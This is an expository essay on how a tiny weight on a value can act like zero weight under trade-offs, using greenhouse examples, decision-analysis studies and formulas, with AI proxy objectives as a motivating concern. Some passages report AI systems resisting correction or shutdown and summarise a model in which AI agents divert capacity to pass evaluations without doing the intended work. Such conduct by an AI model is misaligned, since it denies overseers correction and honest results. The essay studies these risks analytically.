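# When a tiny weight on a value behaves like a zero weight under extreme trade-offs

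## Weights, exchange rates and the question

An agent that pursues several goods can value one of them and still devote no resources to it. For example, a gardener has a greenhouse of 100 square metres and can plant each square metre with either tomatoes or flowers. A square metre yields 5 kilograms of tomatoes or 20 flowers. The gardener scores a season by adding one point for each kilogram of tomatoes and a tenth of a point for each flower, so a square metre of tomatoes adds 5 points and a square metre of flowers adds 2. Planting half the greenhouse with each crop scores 350, while planting only tomatoes scores 500, the highest possible score. The gardener therefore grows no flowers, and the greenhouse looks exactly like that of a neighbour who places no value on flowers.

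When does a small concern for something lead to the same outcome as no concern at all? Economists and decision analysts (people who help others choose among options with several merits) have worked on parts of this question for decades. It comes up in AI safety because people may hand large decisions to systems whose goals they have specified or trained imperfectly. Much of the worry is about goals that leave something out, as in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's examples of futures that lack a single human value. But a system's goals might include everything people care about and give one item too little weight, which in the greenhouse example is just as bad as leaving that item out.

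Whether a tenth of a point per flower is a small weight depends on how many flowers a square metre yields. If it yielded 60 instead of 20, it would add 6 points, and the same gardener with the same tastes would grow only flowers.

### The terms

A *value* is any feature of outcomes that an agent considers worth having more of. For example, someone choosing a flat may value quiet. To combine several values into a single score, the agent multiplies each one by a number, called its *weight*, and adds the results. A teacher does this when calculating a grade with a weight of 60 per cent on the final exam and 40 per cent on coursework.

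An *exchange rate* is how much of one value an agent will give up for one more unit of another. A commuter who would pay two dollars more in monthly rent for each mile closer to work has an exchange rate of two dollars a mile. Decision analysts usually call this a value trade-off, which *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines as how much an agent must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. The textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) treats it as the central issue in any choice between competing objectives when the consequences are certain.

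The *opportunity cost* of a good is the amount of other goods that the same resources could have produced. For example, the opportunity cost of an evening at the cinema is the pay from working overtime instead. The greenhouse result comes from comparing the exchange rate, which describes the agent, with the opportunity cost, which describes the agent's circumstances. The gardener will give up at most 0.1 kilograms of tomatoes for a flower, but growing one uses space that would have produced 0.25 kilograms, so the gardener grows no flowers.

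An *optimizer* is anything that searches the available options for the one that scores highest on some objective, such as a traveller who sorts flights by price and takes the first. The objective may be a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true one. One example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* is that people care about health but measure step counts.

A proxy can go wrong by *omission*, when it does not depend on some value. A route planner that minimises travel time, for example, leaves out scenery. It can also go wrong by *misweighting*, when it includes the value but gives it too little or too much weight relative to the others, like a parent who cares about a child's swimming lessons but lets any errand cancel them. In Neth's framework, the standard for the correct weights is the true utility function, which is sensitive to everything that matters and has the trade-offs right. Neth mostly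 studies proxies that depend on only some of the relevant features, and separately mentions the case where the true utility function is a weighted sum αx + βy and someone who does not know the weights uses x + y.

One of Neth's examples shows that these faults can differ greatly or only slightly. True utility is the sum of two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best reachable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

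If the proxy includes beauty at half its true weight, the same constraint puts the optimum at about 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. The total is 6.47, a loss of less than 3 per cent. If the proxy includes beauty at a thirtieth of its true weight, the optimum is 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, the same as when it omits beauty entirely. We therefore learn very little about how harmful a proxy is from knowing only that it is misweighted.

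### A weight has no size of its own

The number used as a weight depends on the units, which makes it hard to call a thirtieth small and a half not, or to find the size at which the trouble starts. If the gardener starts to record tomatoes in grams or tonnes and leaves flowers as they were, the number changes.

| Unit for tomatoes | Points per unit of tomatoes | Points per flower | Flower weight ÷ tomato weight | Best plan |
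|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | All tomatoes |
| Kilogram | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | All tomatoes |
| Tonne | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | All tomatoes |

The weight on tomatoes rises a millionfold between the first row and the last, yet all three systems give every possible planting the same score, so the gardener makes the same choice. Someone who saw only the weights would conclude from the first row that the gardener is devoted to flowers, and from the last that the gardener hardly cares about them. Analysts often scale weights to add up to one, but this only removes a factor common to all the weights, and the ratio between them depends on the units as much as before.

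Decision analysts face the same issue in a less obvious form, because many of their methods use scores instead of units such as grams and tonnes. They give the worst option on each attribute 0 and the best 100, then weight the scores. Each point is a hundredth of the difference between worst and best, so the weight depends on the size of that difference.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, illustrate this with an apartment hunter who values a cut in rent from $300 to $280 as much as a cut in the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. Suppose that, for the apartments on offer, the $20 covers 10 points of the rent scale and the 10 miles cover 50 points of the distance scale. For the two gains to count equally, rent needs five times the weight of distance. Now suppose that 15 and 5 miles had been the worst and best distances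 on offer. The same 10 miles would cover all 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight. The ratio of the weights doubles because the apartments cover a narrower range of distances, even though the person's preferences are unchanged and the exchange rate is two dollars a mile in both cases.

When value rises in a straight line with an attribute, the attribute's weight relative to the others must change in proportion to its range. For example, the weight must double if the range doubles and fall to a tenth if the range shrinks to a tenth.

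### How people set weights when the range changes

People are bad at adjusting weights for range. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) quotes Keeney (1992), who called too little sensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake".

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested it on psychology students. In their first experiment, the students weighted six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant, with explicit instructions to take the ranges into account. The experimenters then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute in each problem (break-ins per year for the apartments, environmental damage for the plants) and asked for new weights. Twenty students gave usable answers, for a total of 40 revised weights. Only one of these was correct, and 19 moved in the right direction, about as many as expected by chance.

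The required changes were small, so the second experiment used a very simple problem. Three cars differed in mileage (10, 20 and 30 miles to the gallon) and heaviness. The students learned that the experimenter counted mileage twice as much as heaviness, which gives weights of 0.667 and 0.333. They then had to say whether the weights should change if someone discovered a way to double every car's mileage. Of the 34 students who got the question in this form, 24 answered no and five gave the right answer, 0.8 and 0.2. Another group, whose instructions hinted strongly that the weights had to change, did worse, with only 7 of 35 moving them in the right direction.

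The 24 students unintentionally changed the exchange rate. After the doubling, each point on the mileage scale stands for twice as many miles per gallon. With the weight still at two thirds, one extra mile per gallon makes up for half as many pounds of car as before. If the range had grown a millionfold and the weight had stayed the same, the exchange rate would have fallen by a factor of a million. A value can therefore lose nearly all its influence while its weight stays the same.

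In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) later measured the shortfall. They tested two ways of eliciting weights, and with both, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Their index of adjustment is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they do not adjust at all. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

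The wording of the question strongly affects the weights people give. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods using job offers that differed in attributes such as salary and vacation. Salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000, and vacations ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. When Fischer asked how important each range was, the answers for vacation did not rise when its range doubled. A second method asked for a ratio between the two differences, such as whether going from 5 to 25 vacation days mattered a fifth as much as going from $25,000 to $35,000. A third had people lower the top salary until the salary range mattered as much as the vacation range. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for plain importance, 0.62 for the ratio question, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for the salary adjustment. The more directly a question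 makes people compare an amount of one good with an amount of another, the closer they come to a stable exchange rate, though none of the methods fully produced one. A later experiment with four methods, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found the same gap between direct ratings and the comparative methods.

Fischer's ratio question is a form of *swing weighting*, which has become standard advice. The British government's guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, tells analysts to start by asking which criterion has the most significant swing between the worst option and the best. That swing gets a weight of 100, and a swing that matters half as much gets 50. The guide forbids basing weights on importance alone. In its example, everyone agrees that safety is very important in a family car, but safety should get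 a low weight if all the cars under review are about equally safe.

Monat gives the example of a buyer who ignores this. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and three other attributes 0.1 each. Because each attribute is scaled from worst to best, the $200 gap spans the whole price scale, and the cheapest car wins although it is worst, or joint worst, on everything else. A full correction would cut the weight on price to about 0.18 and reverse the result. Monat calculates that a partial correction, at the level Fischer's subjects reached with swing weights, would cut it only to 0.507, and the cheapest car would still win by roughly 5.1 points to 4.9.

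Monat's remedy is to let people keep their sense of how important each attribute is, and to anchor the scales to the best and worst values in the decision-maker's experience, aspirations or imagination. This seems sensible for cars, but it would be less useful for outcomes larger than anything the decision-maker has experienced or imagined.

Errors in weights are often harmless, though. In the first experiment by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, the students' faulty weights led to a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. There were only five apartments to choose from, most of the required corrections were below 20 per cent, and small errors near an optimum tend to make little difference. The result offers some reassurance about small errors over small ranges, but none about a thousandfold error or an optimizer with far more options.

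Answers about money and risk suggest how large such errors could become. Baron describes a study in which Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. People offered only about 20 per cent more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller reduction is worth $100 and the larger $120, each reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth $25 in the first answer and $10 in the second. Baron points out that if the pattern continues toward smaller reductions, the dollars per unit can grow without limit. Real diminishing returns might explain a little of the drop from $25 to $10, but hardly all of it, because both reductions are so small. An exchange rate taken from one of these answers and applied at a very different scale could be wrong by almost any factor.

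### Tiny compared with what

The unit and the range can make a weight look any size, so "tiny" has to refer to something they don't affect. The exchange rate is a better candidate, since a flower is worth 100 grams of tomatoes whether the gardener writes that as 100 grams or as 0.0001 tonnes. But an exchange rate is only high or low relative to the opportunity cost. The gardener's flowers lose because each is worth 100 grams of tomatoes, and growing one means giving up 250 grams. If flowers could also grow on a wall where tomatoes cannot, without giving up tomatoes or anything else, a gardener who valued them a thousand times less would still plant them there. A weight is therefore tiny, in the sense that affects what an agent does, when the exchange rate it implies is far below the good's opportunity cost. How far below it must fall before the good gets nothing can be calculated and depends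 on how quickly returns diminish.

Vast scale can affect this comparison through total resources, the range of outcomes, and the amount of one good that must be given up to gain another. People who say that an agent operates at vast scale often mean all three, but they have different effects.

Adding resources does not necessarily change how they are divided. If the greenhouse were a million times larger, with the same yields per square metre, the best plan would still be to grow only tomatoes, and the number of flowers forgone would rise from 2,000 to 2 billion. But more resources can sometimes help the neglected good. Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that a donor who wants to do good should give everything to one charity rather than split it between, say, CARE and the American Cancer Society. The economics site Econlib (2008) explains that unless a donor is both very rich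 and very generous, the world's most important cause will still be the most important after the gift, so a small donor has no reason to switch causes partway through. The second cause begins to receive something only when a donor has enough money to nearly solve the first problem.

The effect of a wider range of outcomes depends on how the weight was set. If the weight applies to a natural unit, such as a number of points per flower, a wider range doesn't change the exchange rate. If it applies to a scale that runs from worst to best, widening the scale makes each unit count for less, as it did for the students with the cars. People may also have chosen a weight by comparing modest amounts, and the experiments give little reason to trust that weight for enormous amounts.

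The most direct threat to a weight is a change in how much of one good must be given up to get another. Suppose a second gardener counts a flower at 0.3 points. At the original yields, a square metre of flowers adds 6 points and a square metre of tomatoes adds 5, so this gardener grows only flowers. Then a better variety doubles the tomato yield. A square metre of tomatoes now adds 10 points, each flower takes the place of half a kilogram of tomatoes instead of a quarter, and the gardener stops growing flowers. The gardener still counts a flower at 0.3 points, which was enough the year before. An agent that becomes very good at producing one thing gives up more of it whenever it uses the same land, energy or time for something else, so a weight that people tested under the old trade-offs may fail under the new ones.

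Neth thinks proxies are especially worrying in AI because training applies a lot of optimization pressure and because a system deployed across the planet does more damage than one person with a bad objective. A gardener who misses the flowers can raise their weight next spring, but an AI system that resists correction keeps its original weight. Neth also considers letting an AI system pursue its proxy until things get worse and then switching it off, but warns that the system may not allow this. There is some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though how much of it is role-play remains unclear.

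## Constant exchange rates and the threshold weight

The greenhouse result holds for any two goods that an agent trades off at constant rates. Suppose an agent has R units of a resource, such as land, energy or machine time, and can turn each unit into either k units of good A or one unit of good B. Its score is A + wB, where w is its weight on B. The agent will therefore give up at most w units of A for one more unit of B, however much it has of either. Producing that unit of B means forgoing k units of A.

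If the agent uses b units of the resource for B and the rest for A, its score is

k(R − b) + wb = kR + (w − k)b

The term kR is the same whatever the agent chooses. Each unit of the resource that goes to B changes the score by the same amount, w − k. If w is below k, each unit lowers the score and the agent makes no B, while if w is above k, each unit raises the score and the agent makes only B. In both cases the best choice gives everything to one good and nothing to the other, which economists call a *corner solution*. The *threshold weight*, below which an agent devotes no resources to a value, is k here.

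The table shows the scores for an agent with 100 units of the resource and a k of 10.

| Weight on B | Score if all A | Score if half and half | Score if all B | B produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 505 | 10 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 1,000 | 995 | 990 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 1,010 | 100 |

Weights of 0, 1 per cent of the threshold k and 99 per cent of k all lead to 1,000 units of A and no B. A tiny weight is equivalent to zero in exactly this sense, and so is a fairly large weight below k.

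At a weight of exactly 10, every split scores 1,000, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Such ties are very rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) proved in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* that for almost every set of positive weights, all the best options give the same amount of each good. With two goods, the exceptions are at most a countable list of ratios between the weights, so a ratio drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certainly not one of them. The proof makes no assumptions about the set of options, so the result also holds when the trade-offs aren't straight lines.

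The dead zone below the threshold also appears in a graph of the best score the agent can reach against its weight on B. In the example, the score stays at 1,000 for every weight from 0 to 10, then rises by 100 for each further point of weight. The slope at any weight is the amount of B the agent makes, so the graph is flat exactly where the weight has no effect. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same kind of graph for agents that make a series of decisions. When the score is a weighted sum, the graph consists of straight segments that get steeper as the weight rises.

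*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls weighted sums "by far the most popular" way to combine several objectives in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent whose actions bring rewards and change the situation it faces next. This describes how researchers write objectives down, but a trained AI system could have goals that combine in some other way.

### How technology moves the threshold

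An invention can move the threshold, as the better tomato variety did in the greenhouse. Take an agent with 1,000 units of the resource, a weight of 50 on B and a k of 1. It makes only B, because that scores 50,000, while making only A scores 1,000. Then someone discovers a process that turns one unit of the resource into 1,000 units of A. This raises the threshold from 1 to 1,000, so the agent's weight on B drops from 50 times the threshold to a twentieth of it. Making only A now scores 1,000,000, while making only B still scores 50,000, so the agent stops making B.

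If 50 is the right weight, the agent is right to switch, because the discovery has made something valuable easier to produce. If the right weight is 5,000, the agent does what it should before the discovery, and nobody could tell from its choices that its weight is a hundred times too low. After the discovery, it should still make only B, which would be worth 5,000,000 at the right weight. Instead it makes A worth 1,000,000 and loses 80 per cent of the possible value.

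This makes testing difficult, because someone who watches the agent while k is 1 learns only that its weight is above 1. To find out whether the weight is above 1,000, the tester has to offer choices in which gaining one unit of B means giving up 1,000 units of A, and before the discovery such choices may be only hypothetical.

Progress that makes both goods equally easier to produce does not harm B. If one unit of the resource can make either 1,000 units of A or 1,000 units of B, making one unit of B again means giving up one unit of A, and the old weight of 50 is more than enough. The danger comes from uneven progress, and it is greatest for goods that are hard to produce any faster, such as an hour of a friend's company.

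### How much a flipped allocation costs

A wrong weight can eliminate B entirely and still cause only a small loss. Let R be 1,000 and k be 1, and suppose the right weight on B is 1.05 but the agent uses 0.95. The agent should make 1,000 units of B, worth 1,050, but instead makes 1,000 units of A, worth 1,000. The loss is under 5 per cent because the two plans are almost equally good at these weights.

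More generally, if the right weight is v and v is above k, an agent that makes only A loses a fraction 1 − k/v of the best possible value. The loss is half when v is twice k, and 99 per cent when v is a hundred times k. It is the same whether the agent's own weight is 0.95 or zero, as long as that weight is below k. But a small error in the weight can cause only a small loss here, because the error matters only if k lies between the wrong weight and the right one.

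These figures assume that the goods' true value is also a weighted sum. The loss can be far worse if people need some of both. Suppose a crew loads a boat that holds 1,000 crates with A crates of food and B crates of water, and the cargo is worth the square root of A × B, so it is worth nothing if either is missing. The best cargo has 500 crates of each and is worth 500. An agent that packs by weighted sum with a weight of 0.95 on water takes 1,000 crates of food and no water, which is worth nothing.

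The agent's weight of 0.95 was within about 5 per cent of the true exchange rate at the best cargo, because with 500 crates of each on board, one more crate of water is worth about as much as one more crate of food. Raising the weight to 1.05 doesn't help, because the agent then packs 1,000 crates of water and no food. At a weight of exactly 1, it is indifferent between all the ways of filling the boat and would pack the right one only by luck. The crew's exchange rate depends on what is already on board, so no fixed weight can reproduce it.

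### Frontiers with corners and curves

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible outcomes in which an agent can't raise one value without lowering another. So far it has been a straight line from all A to all B, because every unit of the resource has been equally good for making A. The frontier changes shape when some resources suit one good better than the other.

Suppose a tree shades 10 of the greenhouse's 100 square metres. A shaded square metre can yield 1 kilogram of tomatoes or, as in the sun, 20 flowers. Each flower therefore displaces 0.05 kilograms of tomatoes in the shade and still displaces 0.25 in the sun. The gardener who counts a flower at a tenth of a point now plants 200 flowers in the shade and keeps the tomatoes in the sun. The weight now has two thresholds instead of one, at 0.05 and 0.25. Below 0.05 the gardener plants no flowers, at any weight between the two the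 gardener plants the same 200, and above 0.25 flowers fill the greenhouse.

The frontier now has two straight segments that meet at a corner, and the gardener stays at that corner over a wide range of weights. Something similar happens when an agent makes a series of decisions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the attainable outcomes in its setting form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. For any positive weights, at least one best outcome is at a corner. As the weight on a value rises, the best outcome typically stays at one corner for a while, then jumps to the next.

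With more grades of land, the straight stretches get shorter and the frontier looks more like a smooth curve. A convenient example is the quarter circle x² + y² = R², where x is the amount of A and y is the amount of B. Near any point on this curve, making one more unit of B means giving up y/x units of A. This exchange rate is zero when the agent has no B and rises as it makes more. An agent that maximizes x + wy keeps adding B until the exchange rate equals its weight, at y/x = w. The amount of B is then wR/√(1 + w²), which is close to wR when w is small.

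With R equal to 1,000, the quarter circle and the straight line (with k equal to 1) compare as follows.

| Weight on B | B on the straight line | B on the quarter circle | A on the quarter circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | just under 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 999.95 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 689 | 725 |
| 1.05 | 1,000 | 724 | 690 |

The quarter circle has no threshold, so any positive weight on B yields some B. A weight of 0.01 yields 10 units of B and reduces A by a twentieth of a unit. Mistakenly using a weight of 0.95 instead of 1.05, which eliminated B on the straight line, here reduces B from 724 units to 689 and lowers the total value by about 0.13 per cent.

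But a tiny weight can still be almost as bad as a weight of zero. If the right weight is 1, the agent should make about 707 units of each good, for a total of 1,414. An agent that ignores B gets 1,000, which is 414 less. An agent with a weight of 0.01 gets 1,010, so it recovers only 10 of those 414 points.

A frontier that curves outward can also have a threshold, which is the amount of A given up for the first unit of B. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the first bit of beauty requires giving up a nineteenth as much happiness. This is why half the true weight on beauty was enough to produce some beauty, but a thirtieth was not.

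Frontiers can also bend inward, for instance when starting production uses up resources. Suppose the agent has 1,000 units of the resource and a k of 1, but must spend 100 units on a plant before it can make any B. It can make 1,000 units of A or 900 of B, so the threshold weight is 1,000/900, or about 1.11. A mix of 500 units of A and 400 of B lies on the frontier, because no other plan has more of one good without less of the other. But the agent won't choose it at any weight, because one of the two extremes always scores higher. Klemenc and Scagliotti note that when the attainable outcomes lack a suitable convex shape, some points on the frontier may never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights.

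### Which shape to expect at vast scale

If an agent with enormous resources makes both goods from one all-purpose resource, such as energy, and has built one good plant for each, it can build a million copies. Each copy turns the same amount of energy into the same output, so making the millionth unit of B means giving up as much A as making the first, and the frontier is a straight line. The resources needed for setup also matter less when the total is large. In the example of the plant that takes 100 units to set up, an agent with a million units of the resource has a threshold weight of 1.0001, compared with 1 if setup required nothing.

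But copying alone doesn't straighten every frontier. If the agent in the quarter-circle example doubles everything it has, its new frontier is a quarter circle twice as large, and it still chooses y/x = w. A frontier is straight only if the same inputs serve both goods equally well. Suppose A takes mostly metal and B takes mostly energy. An agent that makes only A will run out of metal and have energy left over, so it can make its first units of B while giving up very little A. Some places and materials will also be nearly useless for A, like the shaded corner of the greenhouse.

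The most plausible frontier at vast scale may therefore be straight for most of its length, with a short curve or a few corners at each end. A value with a tiny weight would then receive only the resources that are poorly suited to making anything else. The amount would depend on what the agent wants most and how flexible its technology is. An agent that could turn any kind of matter or energy into A would leave very little for that value.

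### A threshold in a model of AI agents

A threshold can also work in people's favour, when the small weight is on something they don't want. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance evaluations without delivering the intended software. It cares about the firm's expected profit and a proxy score from the task. The owner does not value the score, but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

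The score is ψ log(1 + b/b₀), where b is the capacity the agent diverts, ψ is its weight on the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the reward for further diversion tapers off. The first unit of diversion adds ψ/b₀ to what the agent cares about. It also costs the business income that this unit would have earned. If no agent diverts anything, that income is γTC^(γ−1), where C is the firm's total capacity, T is productivity (adjusted for the supply of labour) and γ measures how strongly output responds to useful AI work. An agent is therefore content to divert nothing as long as

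ψ ≤ γTb₀C^(γ−1)

In Pinter's example, γ is 0.2, b₀ is 0.1, and T and C are both 1, so the threshold is 0.020. If the other agents do only useful work, an agent with a weight of 0.01 also does only useful work, as it would if it gave the score no weight. In the paper's words, an agent "can have a misaligned objective without necessarily acting on it."

The threshold is less safe than it looks because it depends on what other agents do. Diversion raises the chance of a common loss, which in this example destroys 99 per cent of output. Agents who expect a lot of diversion expect useful work to earn less, so a smaller weight is enough to make them divert. From a weight of about 0.0167, outcomes with substantial diversion become possible alongside the outcome with none. At 0.023 there are three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. Above about 0.0272,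 only the outcome with the most diversion remains.

Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate values for real systems. The paper also reports an exercise in which four language models suggested values for some of the parameters. All twelve of their central assessments put the weight somewhat above the threshold, with between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity diverted. These are guesses by language models about hypothetical firms, so they are weak evidence of how AI agents behave.

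Under this formula, growth can raise or lower the threshold. If productivity doubles, the threshold doubles, because each unit of capacity diverted costs more income. This is the same effect as the rise in k. But if only capacity grows, the threshold falls, because each extra unit of useful work adds less than the one before. With γ at 0.2, a tenfold increase in capacity cuts the threshold from 0.020 to about 0.003. An agent with a weight of 0.01 would start to divert some capacity once the total reached about 2.4 times its original size.

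That second effect depends on diminishing returns to useful work. Pinter also considers constant returns, where, at given prices and a given risk of loss, each unit of useful work earns the same however much the agent does. The agent then aims to divert a fixed amount, whatever its capacity. If its weight is too low to justify diverting the first unit, that amount is zero.

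## Diminishing returns: when a small weight gets nothing, something or nearly everything

Most of the agents so far value the thousandth unit of a good as much as the first. Suppose instead that the gardener can use only 300 kilograms of tomatoes a year, which take 60 square metres to grow. Any more would rot, so the gardener plants 800 flowers on the other 40 square metres, and would do the same if a flower counted for a billionth of a point instead of a tenth. Now suppose that the gardener can use any quantity of tomatoes but has room for only 50 flowers. At the same tenth of a point, even the first flower is worth less than the tomatoes it displaces, so the gardener grows none.

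Limits like these are an extreme form of *diminishing returns*, where each additional unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The decline is usually gradual, and how much a lightly weighted good gets depends on how fast its returns diminish compared with those of competing goods.

### Four agents with the same weight

Suppose one unit of a resource makes either one unit of good A or one unit of good B. An agent with R units makes x of A and y of B, so x + y = R, and each extra unit of B always means one less unit of A. The agent's score is the value of A plus w times the value of B.

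The value of each good either rises in a straight line with its amount or follows the natural logarithm, ln. The logarithm rises by about 0.69 whenever the amount doubles, so going from one unit to two adds as much value as going from a million to two million.

The *marginal value* of a good is the value per unit that a little more of it adds. It is constant when value is a straight line, and 1/x when value is ln x. As long as A and B have different marginal values, the agent can raise its score by moving resources to the good with the higher marginal value. It stops when the two are equal or when it has nothing left to move.

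If both values are linear, the score is x + wy. As before, an agent makes no B if its weight is below a threshold, which is 1 here.

If only B's returns diminish, the score is x + w ln y. The marginal value of B is w/y, which equals A's marginal value of 1 when y = w. The agent makes w units of B and uses the rest of its resources to make A, however many resources it has.

If the returns to both goods diminish, the score is ln x + w ln y. The marginal values 1/x and w/y are equal when y = wx, so B receives a fixed share of the resources, w/(1 + w).

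If only A's returns diminish, the score is ln x + wy. The marginal value of A falls to w when x reaches 1/w. Until then the agent makes only A, and after that it puts every additional unit into B.

The table shows how much B each agent makes when w is one millionth.

| Score | R = 10³ | R = 10⁹ | R = 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + wy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x + w ln y | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| ln x + w ln y | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
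| ln x + wy | 0 | 999 million | 10¹⁵ minus a million |

With 1,000 units of the resource, none of the four agents makes more than a thousandth of a unit of B, so they are hard to tell apart. With 10¹⁵ units, the first makes no B and the last spends all but a billionth of its resources on B.

As scale grows, the share of resources going to the good whose marginal value falls faster shrinks toward zero, and a larger weight does not prevent this. In the second row, raising the weight on B from a millionth to 1,000 gives B 1,000 units, which is still only a trillionth of the resources when R is 10¹⁵. In the last row, A's share shrinks toward zero instead. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill about how good the future could be, makes the same comparison between moral views. A value that grows in proportion to resources eventually overtakes any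 value that grows more slowly.

Diminishing returns to A also change what happens when technology makes A easier to produce. Suppose each unit of the resource can now make 1,000 units of A. The agent with the score x + w ln y cuts B to a thousandth of its former amount, because each unit of B now displaces 1,000 times as much A. But if the value of A is logarithmic, the thousandfold gain just adds a constant to the score, so the agent divides its resources exactly as before, even though the same invention wiped out B under constant exchange rates.

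For the same reason, the weight in ln x + w ln y does not depend on units. Recording A in grams instead of kilograms only adds a constant to the score. Unlike the weights in the other three scores, a weight of 0.25 here means that B receives a quarter as much of the resource as A, whatever the units.

### Between the straight line and the logarithm

The straight line and the logarithm belong to a larger family, in which the marginal values are x^(−a) and w·y^(−b). The exponents say how quickly returns diminish. At an exponent of 0 they don't diminish at all. At 1, doubling the amount halves the marginal value, as with the logarithm, and at 2, doubling the amount cuts it to a quarter. Setting the two marginal values equal and solving for y gives

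y = w^(1/b) · x^(a/b)

The ratio a/b determines how B grows as A grows. If a and b are equal, the two goods keep fixed shares as they grow. If a is half of b, B grows only tenfold when A grows a hundredfold. If a is twice b, B grows a hundredfold when A grows tenfold, and eventually overtakes A.

The weight sets the level from which B grows, and b determines how much a small weight lowers that level. A weight of one millionth multiplies B by a millionth when b is 1, by a thousandth when b is 2, and by a trillionth when b is ½. The reduction is smaller when b is 2 because the agent values the first small amounts of B so highly.

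The formula gives x + w ln y when a is 0 and b is 1, and ln x + w ln y when both are 1. It fails when b is 0, but solving for x instead gives x = w^(−1/a), which equals the last agent's 1/w when a is 1. Three other pairs of exponents, again with w at one millionth, give the following amounts of B.

| a | b | R = 10³ | R = 10⁹ | R = 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 999,000 | 999 billion |
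| 1 | ½ | 0.000001 | 998,000 | 969 trillion |

In the first row, B's amount grows a millionfold from left to right while its share of the resources shrinks a millionfold. So whether growth is good or bad for B depends on whether people care about its share or its amount. In the last row, returns to both goods diminish, but B's diminish more slowly, and its share rises from a billionth to 97 per cent.

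The scale at which a lightly weighted good catches up depends on the gap between the exponents. When a is larger than b, B catches up with A at x = w^(−1/(a−b)). With a weight of one millionth, that is a million units for an agent with the score ln x + wy, but 10⁶⁰ units if a is 1.1 and b is 1.

The universe may not be big enough for such small differences in returns to matter much. Forethought estimates that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. If A grew by that factor, the amount of B per unit of A would rise only about elevenfold with exponents of 1.1 and 1, compared with 20-billion-fold with exponents of 1 and ½. The claim that returns matter more than weights is exact only in the limit, and at any finite scale a small enough weight can matter more than a small difference in returns.

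### What the first unit is worth

An agent may make no B even when B has diminishing returns. One example is the score x + w ln(1 + y), which is close to x + w ln y when y is large. At 1,000 units of B, ln y is 6.908 and ln(1 + y) is 6.909. But the marginal value of B is w/(1 + y), which is never more than w. If w is below 1, even the first small amount of B is worth less than the A it displaces, so the agent makes none at any scale.

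In general, an agent that makes only A will start to make B if B's marginal value at zero, multiplied by the weight, exceeds the marginal value of the last bit of A. When no good has increasing returns, the threshold weight is therefore

(marginal value of A at R) ÷ (marginal value of B at 0)

If the marginal value of B grows without limit as the amount of B approaches zero, the threshold is zero, and the agent makes some B at any positive weight. This is true of ln y and of every score in the family above with b greater than 0. With ln(1 + y), the marginal value rises no higher than 1, so the threshold is above zero. Pinter's AI agents had a threshold because the marginal value they placed on diverted capacity was also limited.

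The threshold can also shrink as the agent's resources grow, because each additional unit of A adds less to the score. With the score ln x + w ln(1 + y), the threshold weight is 1/R. An agent with a weight of one millionth makes no B until it has more than a million units of the resource, but with a billion units it makes about 999 units of B.

An unlimited marginal value ensures that B gets something, but that may be very little. Suppose the value of B is 2√y, so that its marginal value, 1/√y, grows without limit near zero. If the value of A is linear, an agent that gives B a weight of one millionth makes only a trillionth of a unit of B. If B comes only in whole units, such as houses or elephants, it gets nothing.

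Testers could find out which of the two logarithms an agent has only by offering it choices in which B is close to disappearing.

Goods that already exist elsewhere can also bring back the threshold. Suppose an agent cares about all the A and B in the universe, and there are already 10²⁰ units of each. Its score is ln(10²⁰ + x) + w ln(10²⁰ + y), where x and y are the amounts it makes. If it can make a billion units in total, it can change either marginal value by only about one part in 100 billion. Both values are practically constant, as they are for the gardener, so at a weight of one millionth the agent makes no B. If it counted only what it made itself, it would make 1,000 units of B.

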